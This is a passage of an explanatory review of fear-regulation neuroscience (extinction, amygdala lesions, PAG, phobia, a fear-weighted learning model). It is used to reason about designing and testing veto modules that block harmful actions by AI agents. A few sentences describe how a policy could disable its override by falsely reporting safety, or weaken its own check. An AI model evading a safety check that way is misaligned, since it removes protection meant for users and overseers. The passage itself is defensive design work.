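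Researchers also disagree about whether the infralimbic cortex has to be active each time the animal recalls that the tone is harmless. *Neural circuits for the adaptive regulation of fear and extinction memory* (Plas, Tuna and colleagues, 2024) reviews the conflicting results. In one set of experiments, silencing infralimbic cells during extinction left rats more fearful the next day, but silencing them during the later test made no difference. Similarly, mice in the barrier experiments needed the visual cortex only for learning. But in a similar extinction experiment with mice, silencing the infralimbic cells during the test brought freezing back, and experiments with drugs gave consistent results. Plas and colleagues suggest that some tests were too short to reveal the effect.

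Extinguished fear can easily return after time has passed, after a new shock, or when the animal hears the tone in a different place. Plas and colleagues consider this strong evidence that extinction adds a competing memory and leaves the old one intact. The hippocampus helps determine which memory applies. Activating its connection to the infralimbic cortex made fear return even in the place where the rats had lost it, and silencing the connection reduced the return of fear elsewhere. The connection excites inhibitory cells that quieten the infralimbic cortex, which weakens the suppression of fear in an unfamiliar place.

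Patients can relapse after exposure therapy for the same reasons, but in a veto module this fragility could be useful. Suppose a module has learned that a coding agent's mass deletions are harmless in a test repository. If the agent moves to a repository that customers depend on, the module should block mass deletions again. It can do so if it kept its original rule and stored what it learned as an exception for the test repository.

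Repeated extinction may change the fear memory itself. An, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Amount of fear extinction changes its underlying mechanisms*, gave rats three extinction sessions instead of one. The infralimbic response to the tone appeared after the first session and disappeared with further training, even though the rats kept freezing less. After repeated sessions, destroying the inhibitory clusters in the amygdala no longer had an effect, and the connections that fear learning had strengthened became weaker again. An and colleagues propose that extinction works mainly through inhibition at first and through erasure later. If they are right, long training may leave less fear to return, which would also mean less protection if the danger comes back.

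Most of these experiments measure only freezing, which can be misleading. Jonathan Fadok's laboratory at Tulane University trained mice with a tone followed by white noise, so that they froze at the tone and then jumped or darted at the noise. Neuroscience News' *How the Amygdala Decides Between Freezing and Fleeing* reports that one group of cells in the central amygdala supports the jumping and another promotes freezing. Activating the second group early in extinction made the mice freeze instead of flee. An experimenter who measured only freezing would have concluded that the mice had become more afraid, when they had switched from fleeing to freezing.

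### When freezing prevents the animal from avoiding harm

Extinction is useful when a danger has gone. When the danger remains but the animal can prevent the harm by acting, two kinds of learning can conflict. The Pavlovian fear system learns which situations predict harm and responds with automatic withdrawal, including freezing. The instrumental system learns which actions bring reward or punishment in a given situation.

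Joseph LeDoux's laboratory at New York University studied this conflict in rats. A tone sounded for up to 15 seconds, followed by a shock unless the rat crossed to the other half of the cage during the tone. Crossing also stopped the tone. But the tone made the rats freeze, and a freezing rat can't cross, so the automatic reaction led to the harm it is supposed to prevent.

Rats with damage to the infralimbic cortex froze more and avoided fewer shocks over five days of training. Rats with damage to the central amygdala froze less and avoided more shocks in the first session. The central amygdala was also more active in rats with infralimbic damage, which fits the idea that the infralimbic cortex normally restrains it.

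Lesions can't show when the rats need the infralimbic cortex, so the researchers silenced it temporarily with a drug. Silencing it before the first session made the rats freeze more and avoid less through all five days. Silencing it on the fifth day, after the rats had learned to avoid the shock, increased freezing and reduced avoidance for that day only. Trained rats therefore still rely on the infralimbic cortex to suppress freezing, whereas mice no longer need their visual cortex once they have learned to ignore the looming disc.

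The two memories seem to exist side by side. After the first session, some rats received a drug that blocks production of the proteins needed for lasting memories. The next day, rats that had received it in the infralimbic cortex were worse at avoiding the shock, and rats that had received it in the central amygdala were better. The tone still predicted a shock, and the rats had to remember this because the tone was their signal to cross.

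Some rats freeze so much that they never become good at avoiding a shock. Damage to the central amygdala lets these rats avoid the shock but doesn't affect rats that already avoid it well, according to *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward*. The same review concludes that an animal can avoid a very close threat only if its central amygdala is suppressed. Similarly, a veto module that stopped an AI agent halfway through moving a database could leave the data in a worse state than if the agent had finished or never started.

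### How much access the planner needs

**Raising the threshold** requires the planner to have write access to a setting, but the planner need not be connected when the override runs. The vLGN comes closest to this, although the experiments don't establish that the threshold rose. Mederos and colleagues tested their trained mice with full-contrast discs, and the mice might still have fled from something more frightening. That would mean the threshold is higher; otherwise, the brake suppresses the reaction altogether.

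The cortex's access to the vLGN may also be limited. The researchers silenced the cortex while discs were appearing, which showed that mice need it to learn to suppress their reaction, but not that it could produce this learning without any discs. An engineer could impose a similar limit by letting the policy propose a higher threshold that would take effect only after a separate process had checked a run of harmless cases. The check would have to be reliable, because a mistaken change would stay in the brake after the policy had disconnected.

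**Redirecting the response** does not require write access to the override. The override only has to read information from the planner, as the colliculus does when it receives the direction of the shelter. A car's emergency system could similarly take a map of clear lanes from the driving policy and still decide for itself when to swerve. This is safer than write access but not completely safe. A mouse already in its shelter does not flee, so if an override were built the same way, a policy could switch it off by falsely reporting that the agent was safe. The override would have to confirm such reports with its own sensors, or use the policy's information only to choose where to go.

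Suppressing a defensive response requires write access to the override's output at the moment it acts. The infralimbic cortex has this access through the amygdala's inhibitory cells, and the avoidance experiments show why an animal benefits from it. But the suppression can carry over to places where the animal has no better response. When LeDoux's laboratory played the tone to trained rats in a different box, where they could not cross to safety, the rats still froze less than they had early in training. Silencing the infralimbic cortex brought the freezing back. A policy with the same power over its veto module could carry a justified exception into a setting where the justification no longer holds. A safer design would let the policy submit an alternative action, such as completing the database move, and leave the module to decide whether to allow it.

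## Experiments with people: how fear biases choices without stopping them

Researchers can't silence cells in healthy people as they do in mice, but they can pay people to take risks. When a volunteer weighs money against an electric shock, the choices show how much reward is needed to outweigh fear. In these experiments fear seldom made people give up the reward altogether. It worked as a bias rather than an interrupt, making them leave earlier or withdraw more often.

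### Fleeing a virtual predator

Dean Mobbs and his colleagues asked 14 volunteers to lie in a brain scanner and steer a triangle through a maze while a circle chased it. If the circle caught the triangle, the volunteer received one or three shocks. According to *When Fear Is Near* (2007), activity shifted from the ventromedial (lower inner) prefrontal cortex to the PAG as the circle came closer. The shift was stronger when volunteers expected more pain. This fits the threat imminence continuum, in which planning matters most while danger is distant. But the volunteers gained nothing by letting the circle come near, so the task couldn't show how they weighed danger against reward.

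Qi, Hassabis and colleagues (2018), in *How cognitive and reactive fear circuits optimize escape decisions in humans*, had 28 volunteers decide when to move a triangle to the exit of a runway as a predator approached. The triangle started near the exit, and the predator crept towards it from the far end until, at some point, it sped up and attacked. Volunteers earned more money the longer they waited, but if the predator caught the triangle, they lost that trial's money and received a shock. "Fast attackers" attacked from far away, so volunteers had to leave early, while "slow attackers" came close first. The predator's colour showed which kind it was, and both kinds moved at the same speeds.

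The researchers chose the speeds so that nobody could escape once an attack had begun. Quick reactions were useless, so volunteers had to learn from experience how close each kind of predator usually came before attacking.

The volunteers fled slow attackers earlier when the penalty was two shocks than when it was one. The size of the penalty made no detectable difference with fast attackers. The volunteers also rated slow attackers as harder to escape when the penalty was larger, although these predators attacked from the same distances under both penalties.

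The scans covered the two seconds before each volunteer pressed the button to flee. Fast attackers engaged the PAG and the midcingulate cortex, an area on the brain's inner surface that helps control movement. Slow attackers engaged the hippocampus, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex, which lies further back on the brain's inner surface. Qi and colleagues call the first set a "reactive fear" circuit and the second a "cognitive fear" circuit. They also calculated the best moment to flee on each trial, given what the volunteer had learned and how much that person cared about money and shocks. Choices closer to this ideal coincided with more midcingulate activity for fast attackers and more hippocampal activity for slow ones.

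"Reactive" may be a misleading word for the volunteers' escapes. In both conditions they had to leave before the attack, so even the early escapes came from learned expectations. Unlike a mouse that abandons what it was doing to bolt from a disc, the volunteers carried out an escape they had planned all along, and fear changed its timing. Shock size also had less room to affect their timing when attackers were fast, because anyone who waited much longer was likely to lose. Its lack of effect may therefore be due partly to the task, and not to a circuit that is insensitive to the stakes.

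The volunteers had also filled in a questionnaire about their usual level of anxiety. A later analysis of the same escapes showed that more anxious people fled earlier from slow attackers but not from fast ones. Each extra point on the questionnaire raised the chance of fleeing a slow attacker at any given moment by about 5% relative to fast attackers. Anxious volunteers escaped slow attackers more often but earned less money over the whole task. Escape distances varied less with fast attackers, which could have hidden an effect of anxiety, but the result held after a correction for this, so that explanation is less likely. Because the analysis used the same 28 healthy people, it is not independent confirmation or evidence about anxiety disorders.

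If general caution changes only the choices made with time to deliberate, tests of slow decisions would overstate its effect. A developer who makes an AI agent more cautious should therefore also test the agent on decisions it must make quickly.

### What the scans leave open

A scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow nerve cell activity by several seconds, and it can't show that the PAG caused the early escapes. The predator task results also call for caution, because with fast attackers the larger penalty raised PAG activity but the volunteers did not flee any earlier.

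PAG activity doesn't prove that a person feels threatened. *Seven Tesla Evidence for Columnar and Rostral–Caudal Organization* (Fischbach, Satpute and colleagues, 2024) reports PAG responses, measured with a very strong scanner, during a memory task that involved no threat.

The division into two circuits is also uncertain. *A shared threat-anticipation circuit is dynamically engaged at different moments* draws on 220 sets of scans of people waiting for certain or uncertain threats. Both kinds of threat activated overlapping parts of the PAG, the amygdala, the midcingulate cortex and the prefrontal cortex. In *Endogenous opioid system modulates proximal and distal threat signals*, activity in the brainstem and midcingulate cortex rose as a threat approached, but no region became more active as the threat moved away. This reproduces only half of the shift Mobbs's group reported. The rise in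 midbrain activity close to danger is therefore better supported than a switch between separate circuits.

Qi and colleagues suggest testing for causation with drugs or with magnetic pulses through the skull, which briefly disturb the brain tissue beneath. These pulses mainly reach the brain's surface, and causal evidence for an area as deep as the PAG still comes mostly from animals.

### A model that gives fear a weight

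The predator task shows when fear shifts a choice, but not how fear and reward combine. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (Mahajan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model of how they combine that is exact enough to simulate. The model has two learners, one for each of the systems that compete when a rat freezes instead of crossing the cage.

The instrumental system learns Q(s, a), the total reward to expect from taking action a in situation s, with punishments counted as negative rewards. The Pavlovian fear system ignores rewards and learns only how much punishment tends to follow a situation. Call this fear value F(s). After each step the model updates it:

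F(s) ← F(s) + α × [p + γ × F(s′) − F(s)]

p is the punishment just received (zero if there was none), and s′ is the situation the agent has moved into. The learning rate α sets how much one experience changes the value, and the discount factor γ, slightly below one, makes distant punishments count a little less. Because the formula includes F(s′), fear spreads backwards, so a square that leads to a painful square also becomes slightly frightening.

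The instrumental system learns in a similar way, from the error δ between what it expected and what it got:

δ = R + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward or punishment received, and the "max" term is the value of the best action available next. The model then gives every action a tendency:

- for withdrawal actions: (1 − ω) × Q(s, a) + ω × F(s)
- for all other actions: (1 − ω) × Q(s, a)

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1. At 0 fear has no influence, and at 1 the instrumental values have none. The agent then chooses an action at random, and is more likely to choose one with a stronger tendency.

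Suppose walking on is worth 1.0, withdrawing is worth 0.2 and ω is 0.5. With a fear value of 0.4, walking on has a tendency of 0.5 and withdrawing has a tendency of 0.3, so the agent will probably walk on. If the fear value rises to 1.0, the tendency to withdraw rises to 0.6 and withdrawing becomes the more likely choice.

The weight can be fixed or flexible. In the flexible version it depends on Ω, a running average of how large the instrumental system's errors have been in that situation, whether the surprises were good or bad:

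Ω ← (1 − η) × Ω + η × |δ|, and ω = κΩ, up to a maximum of 1

The step size η sets how quickly the average changes, and κ converts the average into a weight. Fear therefore has the most influence when outcomes are surprising, and its influence shrinks as they become predictable.

This rule measures surprise, not danger. If the agent can predict a harm perfectly, its prediction errors shrink, ω falls, and only the instrumental system's weighing of pain against reward protects it. In the simulations, Ω and both sets of values start at zero, so a painful square triggers fear only after the agent has been hurt. That is too late to prevent a harm done in one step, such as a mass deletion.

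The rule also gives the policy indirect write access to its own check. The weight depends on the policy's prediction errors, so a policy that has not yet run into trouble looks reliable, and the check does little to restrain it.

### Strong fear starves the learner of experience

Mahajan and colleagues first ran the model in a grid world, a simulated maze of squares. The agent started in one corner and earned 1 point for reaching the opposite corner. Each painful square subtracted 0.1 points, and one move in ten went sideways instead of in the chosen direction. The researchers totaled the pain and the steps over 1,000 attempts, then averaged those totals over ten runs.

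With fixed weights up to 0.5, more fear meant less pain but more steps. At 0.9 the agent did badly on both. The safest of the three fixed weights was 0.5, and the agent with a flexible weight was almost as safe and needed far fewer steps. Its weight fell during training but settled at 0.42 instead of zero, because the sideways moves never became predictable.

The most fearful agent suffered so much pain because its fear kept it from learning the route to the goal. The instrumental system learns only from the squares the agent visits. Normally, once the agent has reached the goal a few times, the goal's value spreads back along the route and draws the agent forward. Strong fear turns the agent back too early for this to happen, so the squares on the way never gain enough value to offset the fear. The agent wanders around looking for the reward, and since an attempt ends only at the goal, each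 extra step is another chance to slip onto a painful square. In a second maze, with one long painless route and two shorter painful ones, safety improved as the fixed weight rose to about 0.7 and could get worse beyond that.

A third maze offered 0.1 points on the left and 1 point on the right, behind a painful patch that subtracted at least 0.5. An agent without fear chose the two sides about equally often, because delay and pain made the larger reward only slightly better. As the fixed weight rose, less of the larger reward's value spread back to the squares leading to it, and the agent favoured the smaller one. Mahajan and colleagues present this partly as a strength, because the fear system keeps a record of pain that later rewards cannot erase. But a fearful agent can also keep taking a small reward and never learn about the larger one.

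A veto module could do the same to an AI agent that keeps learning, because the agent can't learn a safe way through from actions it never gets to take. One remedy is to loosen the restriction as outcomes become predictable. When the researchers moved the reward halfway through training, the flexible agent found it efficiently, while an agent with a fixed weight of 0.5 stayed stuck in its old pattern.

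The flexible weight's advantage depends on tuning. The researchers searched for suitable values of κ and the step size in each maze, and they claim only that good settings exist. Nearby values gave similar results. But a search like this requires many runs in the same environment, which a developer can do in simulation but not with an agent already deployed.

The simulations also weren't compared with a simpler learner that just counts each punishment more heavily, which might have done equally well. After a reviewer raised this, the researchers conceded in the revised version of *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision making* that they hadn't shown a separate fear system to be necessary. They defend it as a plausible way for a brain to be sensitive to punishment. An engineer isn't bound by what is plausible in a brain, so the simulations alone are a weak reason to build a separate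 module.

### The jellyfish test

To test whether people adjust the influence of fear in this way, the researchers recruited 30 volunteers and analysed data from 28. Each volunteer wore a virtual-reality headset and saw a jellyfish that took on one of four colours. They had about two seconds to touch it or pull their hand back, and then they either received a shock or didn't.

The right response was to touch for one colour and to withdraw for another. The right response led to a shock 20% of the time and the wrong one 80% of the time. For the other two colours, the chance of a shock was 50% whatever the volunteer did, but halfway through the 240 trials these colours switched to the same rules as the first two. If uncertainty raises the weight of fear, volunteers should have withdrawn too readily at first and less so once their choices affected the chance of a shock for all four colours.

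The volunteers learned the task, receiving an average of 89 shocks, compared with about 120 expected from guessing. But direct measures of their behaviour did not confirm the prediction. The tendency to withdraw too often narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.0504), and its decline over the session was far from significant (p = 0.76). Reaction times showed no significant effect either. The researchers note that their measure of choices can't distinguish a fearful withdrawal from a random attempt to see what happens.

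The support comes from comparing four models of the volunteers' behaviour, each adding something to a simple learner. The scores in the table come from an appendix by Mahajan and colleagues. They estimate how badly each model predicts unseen data, so lower is better.

| Model | Score for choices | Score for choices and reaction times |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from outcomes only | 8,201.5 | 12,539.1 |
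| With a constant preference for touching or withdrawing | 7,960.0 | 12,303.0 |
| With that preference and a fixed weight of fear | 7,947.8 | 12,296.4 |
| With that preference and a flexible weight of fear | 7,863.8 | 12,205.5 |

The flexible model predicts best, but the largest improvement comes from the constant preference, which for most volunteers was a preference for touching the jellyfish and was unrelated to learned fear. Adding a fixed weight for fear lowers the score for choices by only 12 points, and making that weight flexible lowers it by another 84.

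Uncertainty only fell during the session, so fear that wore off with time could produce much the same pattern. The researchers acknowledge that a stricter test would include colours that become less predictable. A reviewer also called the task artificial, since pulling away from a real jellyfish doesn't cause a sting. The brain recordings were too noisy to use, so the experiment can't show which circuits might set the weight. It is modest evidence that the influence of fear changes as people learn, and weaker evidence that uncertainty causes the change.

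### A weighted bias is not a hard limit

In a report published by the journal eLife, a reviewer of the first version of *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision making* objected that a weighted sum of fear and reward isn't safe "in any strict sense", because the agent will choose an action that kills it if the promised reward is large enough. The reviewer suggested ruling out options beyond a fixed threshold instead.

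The model's equations bear this out. Walking on has a stronger tendency than withdrawing whenever

Q(walk on) − Q(withdraw) > F(s) × ω / (1 − ω)

The fraction ω / (1 − ω) is the number of units of reward that one unit of fear cancels. That number is one at a weight of 0.5 and nine at a weight of 0.9. Raising the weight makes danger count for more, but at any weight below 1, a large enough reward can still outweigh it. At a weight of exactly 1, rewards no longer count, so the agent has stopped pursuing its goal. Even then no action is ruled out, because the agent chooses at random and sometimes takes an action toward which it has a weaker tendency.

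The researchers replied that the separate fear memory protects the agent "up to a point, of course", because success doesn't overwrite it. They agreed that ruling out options could work better in some cases, especially for an agent that plans ahead, but said they had preferred a simpler model. Their reply doesn't answer the objection to the sum, because even an intact record of past pain can't guarantee safety if the final calculation lets a reward outweigh it.

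Two of the researchers, Mahajan and Seymour, have since described the fear system as a soft constraint in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (2026). They write that some harms may be exchangeable for reward, whereas others, such as severe tissue damage, are "better treated as non-negotiable bounds".

People under mild threat seem to weigh their fear against the reward on offer. In *Costly avoidance of Pavlovian fear stimuli and the temporal dynamics*, volunteers used a computer mouse to choose between gaining a reward and avoiding a cue they had learned to fear. They gave up rewards to avoid the cue, but less often when the reward was high. The path of the mouse pointer showed that information about the feared cue influenced the decision sooner and more strongly than information about the reward. Much of the avoidance lasted to the end of the task, although no shock came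 in 324 trials.

All these experiments use shocks that volunteers have agreed to tolerate, so they can't show how fear affects choices when the harm is unacceptable. Fear might only bias choices, however great the danger, or it might rule some out when a life is at stake.

A veto module can give recoverable losses, such as wasted computing time, a weight in the agent's decision, because a large enough benefit can justify them. Deleting the only copy of a database needs a limit that blocks the action whatever its estimated benefit, because the policy could overestimate that benefit enough to outweigh any penalty.

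A constraint can limit an average without limiting each action. In a common engineering method, which Mahajan and Seymour compare with the fear system, the agent maximises its expected reward while keeping its expected total penalty below a set limit. A disaster with a penalty of 100 units and a one in a thousand chance of happening adds only 0.1 to the expected total, so a limit of 0.2 would allow that risk. Limiting single actions requires a separate check on each one.

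## Patients: what happens when defensive circuits are missing, too strong or uncontrolled

Patients can show what happens when defensive circuits fail, which shock experiments on volunteers with working circuits can't. Some patients have lost part of the circuit to disease, injury or surgery. In others, the circuit reacts to harmless things or has lost the areas that normally regulate it. A veto module can likewise be missing, trigger too easily or run without regulation. Several of these patients would pass the obvious tests, which helps show why these faults need different ones.

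### Approaching snakes without an amygdala

In the 1930s Heinrich Klüver and Paul Bucy of the University of Chicago removed the temporal lobes, the parts of the brain behind the temples, from rhesus monkeys. The monkeys became willing to approach snakes and other dangerous animals, according to the Martinos Center's *It's All in the Eyes*. The operation removed the amygdala and a lot of tissue around it. The monkeys also put all kinds of objects in their mouths and seemed unable to recognise things by sight, so a monkey that reached for a snake may not have known what it was.

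The patient S.M. is a clearer case. Urbach–Wiethe disease, a rare genetic condition, destroyed her amygdala on both sides. Her scores on tests of intelligence, memory, language and perception are normal, so she can recognize a snake. *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues, 2011) describes several attempts to frighten her.

In an exotic pet shop, she held a snake for more than three minutes and rated her fear no higher than 2 out of 10. She asked 15 times whether she could touch one of the larger snakes, although an employee kept warning her that they might bite. Someone had to stop her from touching a tarantula. In a haunted house, she led a group of strangers down dark corridors and poked one of the "monsters" in the head, which scared the actor. Frightening film clips did not scare her, but clips meant to arouse disgust, anger or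 sadness had their usual effect. Over three months, a handheld device prompted her at random moments to rate her emotions, and she gave "afraid" and "scared" the lowest possible rating all 156 times.

For years S.M. had told the researchers that she hated snakes and spiders and tried to avoid them. When they asked why she wanted to touch an animal she knew to be dangerous, she said she was overcome with curiosity. Knowing the danger did not hold her back. A developer who asks an AI agent whether deleting a customer's database would be harmful tests the same kind of knowledge. The agent may answer correctly and still delete the database.

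S.M. has survived holdups at knifepoint and gunpoint and a nearly fatal act of domestic violence. Feinstein and colleagues attribute part of this danger to her difficulty in noticing threats and learning to avoid them. But she also lives in a poor area with a lot of crime, so nobody can say how much of it an intact amygdala would have prevented.

The researchers attribute her fearlessness to a lost connection between the cortical areas that recognise a snake and the parts of the hypothalamus and brainstem that produce a fear response. Both are intact and would work if tested separately. A veto module has the same fault if its detector flags a deletion and its blocking function works, but the flag never reaches that function. The module then blocks nothing, and the developer can't detect the fault from its logs, because a working module would also record no blocks if the agent never attempted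 anything harmful. The developer has to send a known harmful action through a copy of the whole system, where it can do no damage, and check whether the system stops it.

### A second alarm

S.M. felt fear for the first time since childhood when she breathed air containing 35% carbon dioxide through a mask. Nature's *Researchers scare 'fearless' patients* (2013) reports that two other patients with the same disease also became frightened, and that all three felt more fear and panic than 12 healthy volunteers who inhaled the same gas. The patients said they had been afraid of suffocating.

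This surprised the researchers. Feinstein and colleagues had suggested in 2011 that the brainstem probably signals dangers inside the body. But the amygdala can detect carbon dioxide by sensing acidity, so they expected patients without an amygdala to stay calm.

The panic shows that something other than the amygdala can set off a full fear response. The brain has to recognise an external threat such as a snake before it can be frightening, but carbon dioxide changes the body's own chemistry, and sensors in the brainstem detect that change. *Assessing Panic* extends the idea of threat distance to threats inside the body, which are as close as a threat can be. The experiment doesn't show where in the brain the panic starts. The brainstem is a likely place, but Feinstein also named the insular cortex, an area involved in awareness of the body.

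Carbon dioxide acts on the airways, the arteries and the brain at once, so it is hard to tell which signal caused the panic. *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions* (Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues, 2016) therefore used isoproterenol, a drug similar to adrenaline that makes the heart race and acts mainly outside the brain. The researchers gave it to the two other patients, identical twins known as B.G. and A.M. B.G. had a panic attack, as did 4 of 15 healthy women given the same dose. A.M. became anxious but did not panic.

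The twins also needed a higher dose to notice the drug's effects. Most healthy volunteers felt a change in their heartbeat or breathing at 0.5 micrograms, but neither twin felt anything below 2 micrograms. The amygdala may therefore help to detect such changes, even though panic doesn't require it.

A second alarm helps only with the dangers it can detect. S.M.'s fear of suffocating doesn't stop her from reaching for a tarantula. Suppose a coding agent has one module that checks its commands and another that monitors the server for signs of strain. If the first fails, the second will still respond to a runaway process that fills the disk, but it will miss a deletion that doesn't strain the server. A developer can find such gaps by switching off each module in turn and repeating the tests for every kind of harm.

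### How much a few patients can show

Amygdala damage does not affect everyone the way it affects S.M. The review *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* reports that half of the known patients with amygdala damage recognise fear in other people normally, and that infant monkeys with amygdala lesions showed more fear than other monkeys in social encounters. The location of the damage does not fully determine its effects either. B.G. and A.M. are identical twins whose lesions look the same on a scan, yet only one of them panicked.

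The psychologist Hans Markowitsch said in Science News' *No Fear* (2010) that the amygdala cannot act without other brain regions. Those regions also lose a source of signals when the amygdala is gone, and S.M.'s behaviour may partly reflect that loss.

Tests of the twins do support a role for the amygdala in reacting to threats. Bach, Hurlemann and Dolan (2015), in *Impaired threat prioritisation after selective bilateral amygdala lesions*, asked the twins and a comparison group of 16 healthy people to search for a face in a crowd. The comparison group found angry faces faster than happy ones, while the twins found happy faces faster.

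*The human amygdala in threat learning and extinction* (Meijer, Carpino and colleagues, 2026) used ultrasound to disturb the amygdala briefly, because the brain can compensate for a lasting lesion. Twenty-five healthy adults received the ultrasound for about a second at a time while they learned which pictures of snakes came with a shock. Their learning, measured by sweating, was slower at first but caught up by the end of training. They also lost the learned response sooner when the shocks stopped. Ultrasound aimed at the hippocampus in 25 other people had neither effect.

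These results suggest that the amygdala makes learning about threats faster and more durable. They can't show how much learning would remain without it, because ultrasound doesn't switch an area off completely.

Developers of AI agents can study the loss of a module more easily than neurologists can study the loss of a circuit, because they can remove one module from an exact copy of an agent and compare hundreds of runs. They should do this before the copy learns anything further, since a policy that keeps learning may adapt to the loss, as a brain does.

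### Losing only part of the amygdala

Some people in South Africa with Urbach–Wiethe disease have damage only in the basolateral amygdala, the part that learns which cues predict harm. Their central amygdala, which drives freezing, still works. Research from 2012, summarised by NEJM Clinician, compared five women with this damage to 16 healthy women and found that the patients were more sensitive to threat, unlike the fearless S.M. They reacted more strongly to fearful faces shown too briefly to notice. *The role of human basolateral amygdala in ambiguous social threat perception* reports that people with this damage also struggle to ignore a threatening posture when their task is to judge the face.

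*The Basolateral Amygdala Is Essential for Rapid Escape* (Terburg, Scheggia and colleagues, 2018) examined how this sensitivity affects escape. Five people with the damage watched a picture that could suddenly rush towards them on a screen. They could prevent an electric shock by pressing a button fast enough. Escape was easy in one condition and impossible in another. In an intermediate, "imminent" condition, the researchers adjusted the timing so that each person escaped about half the time.

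While the participants waited for the attack, a burst of noise made them blink. The blink is part of the startle reflex, and the threat of a shock makes it stronger. In healthy people this effect was weaker when they had a chance of escaping than when they had none, presumably because they were preparing to act. In people with basolateral damage it was just as strong when they had a chance of escaping as when they had none.

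Because the timing was adjusted, the human results can't show whether the damage makes people worse at escaping. The evidence for that comes from rats in a cage-crossing task like the one LeDoux's laboratory used. When researchers silenced the basolateral amygdala, the rats froze more and escaped less often if the tone lasted one second, but they escaped as often as before if it lasted 15 seconds. A drug that activated certain cells in the central amygdala restored the fast escapes. The silencing often spread slightly beyond the basolateral amygdala, but the drug's effect supports the proposed pathway, in which the basolateral part suppresses freezing by acting on the central part.

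A veto module may also have separate parts for detecting harm and for choosing a response, such as blocking an action, pausing it or letting the agent finish. If the part that chooses fails, the module may still detect every harmful action and block it, even when blocking makes matters worse. Tests that give the module plenty of time would miss this fault, just as tests with the 15-second tone did in rats. The developer needs test cases where the module must decide quickly and blocking is wrong.

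### Phobia: an alarm that rarely gets corrected

*Inferiority or Even Superiority of Virtual Reality Exposure Therapy in Phobias* describes phobic disorders as anxiety about situations that pose little or no actual danger, which people avoid or endure with dread. In a specific phobia the trigger is narrow, such as spiders, heights or blood. Many adults with a phobia know that their fear is excessive, but they still leave the room when they see a spider they know is harmless. S.M. has the opposite problem, because she reaches for a snake even though she knows it is dangerous.

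In the largest international survey, of almost 125,000 adults in 25 countries, 7.4% had had a specific phobia at some time and 5.5% in the past year. *Frequency of and sex distribution in specific phobia subtypes* reports these figures and lists animals as the most common trigger, at 3.8%. *Childhood generalized specific phobia as an early marker of internalizing psychopathology*, which draws on a closely related set of surveys, reports that most people who had ever had a phobia developed it before age 13, and that it persisted in about three-quarters of them. Only 22% had received treatment for it.

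Avoidance helps explain why phobias last so long. Like the mice that could run to a shelter, someone who leaves whenever a dog appears gets no chance to learn that the dog is harmless. People can also stay in a situation but take precautions that prevent this learning. *Persistent defensive reactivity during extensive avoidance training* gives the example of a socially anxious person who goes to a party but speaks quietly and avoids eye contact. If nobody is unkind, the person can credit the precautions. In the experiment, volunteers could press a button to prevent a shock while a warning cue was on the screen. As the title indicates, their defensive reactions persisted through long training, even though the button worked.

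The corresponding fault in a veto module is over-triggering. A test set of harmless actions will reveal it if the set includes the kind the module misjudges. But just as a phobia can be very specific, a module may wrongly block only one type of file transfer and still pass a broad test. The developer can also take a random sample of the actions the module has blocked in use and run them in an isolated copy of the system. This shows what the actions would have done, which the developer can't observe when they are blocked.

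### What exposure therapy achieves

Exposure therapy removes the avoidance. The patient faces the feared object, usually in steps, and stays with it long enough to learn that the expected harm doesn't come. In 1989 the Swedish psychologist Lars-Göran Öst described 20 patients with specific phobias whom he had treated in a single session, averaging about two hours. Around four years later, 90% were still much improved or fully recovered. He had no comparison group, so some might have improved without treatment.

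Randomised trials provide better evidence. Kate Wolitzky-Taylor and her colleagues pooled 33 of them in 2008 and found that exposure had a large effect compared with no treatment. It also worked better than placebo treatments and other kinds of psychotherapy. Patients who faced the real object did better at the end of treatment than those who imagined it or saw it in virtual reality, but not at follow-up. The people in these trials had agreed to face what they feared, which many people with phobias never do.

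Some patients relapse, much as extinguished fear returns in rats. In 2002 Jayson Mystkowski, Michelle Craske and Aileen Echiverri treated people who feared spiders and tested them again later. More fear returned in those who met the spider somewhere other than where they had been treated. In the study by Meijer and colleagues, three unexpected shocks revived a response that volunteers had lost. Disturbing the amygdala during the original learning had made the response fade sooner, but it did not prevent this return.

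A developer who retrains a veto module to reduce its false alarms can expect a similar problem, because good results in the retraining environment may not carry over to others. The module needs testing again in unfamiliar environments. If it keeps learning during use, it also needs testing after a real incident, because a single harmful action may have made it more likely to block many harmless ones.

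### Panic attacks and stimulation of the PAG

People with a phobia misjudge the danger of one kind of thing, but people with panic disorder have attacks of intense fear without any obvious cause. The psychiatrist Donald Klein proposed that these attacks are false alarms from a system that evolved to detect suffocation. Air with 5 to 7% carbon dioxide can bring on an attack in people prone to panic but not in healthy people, according to *Evidence That the Periaqueductal Gray Matter Mediates the Facilitation of Panic-Like Reactions*. *Assessing Panic* reports that healthy people have the same fear and symptoms at a higher dose. This pattern fits an alarm that works normally but has too low a threshold.

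A veto module can raise false alarms because its threshold is too low or because it misjudges one category of action. Raising the threshold fixes the first problem but would be a mistake for the second, since it affects every kind of action. A developer can tell them apart by testing the module on many kinds of action, each in versions ranging from plainly harmless to plainly harmful. If the threshold is too low, the module will start blocking too early for every kind of action, not just one.

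Surgeons have occasionally triggered panic by stimulating the PAG in awake patients. *Panic Disorder* (Del-Ben and Graeff, 2009) reviews these cases. Patients reported terror or a feeling of impending death, a desire to flee and a pounding heart. One patient cried out, "somebody is now chasing me, I'm trying to escape from him." The current had started the response without any threat to detect, and the patient described a pursuer who wasn't there.

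Such reports are rare, and the exact position of the electrode matters. In a group of patients who received PAG stimulation for chronic pain, only electrodes placed higher in the area raised blood pressure. Two of the patients with higher electrodes felt nauseous, sweaty and anxious.

A newer case shows that stimulation can also strengthen a defensive reaction without causing much fear. Klaassen, de Voogd and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulation of the human periaqueductal gray induces threat bradycardia*, tested a 53-year-old man who had an electrode in his PAG to relieve pain from a motorcycle accident. He looked at two faces, one of which meant a shock could come at any time. Expecting a shock tends to slow the heart, as happens when an animal freezes. Weak stimulation of the PAG increased the difference in heart rate between the dangerous and the safe face, but he reported hardly any fear.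 Stimulation about four millimetres away, on the border of the PAG, had no significant effect.

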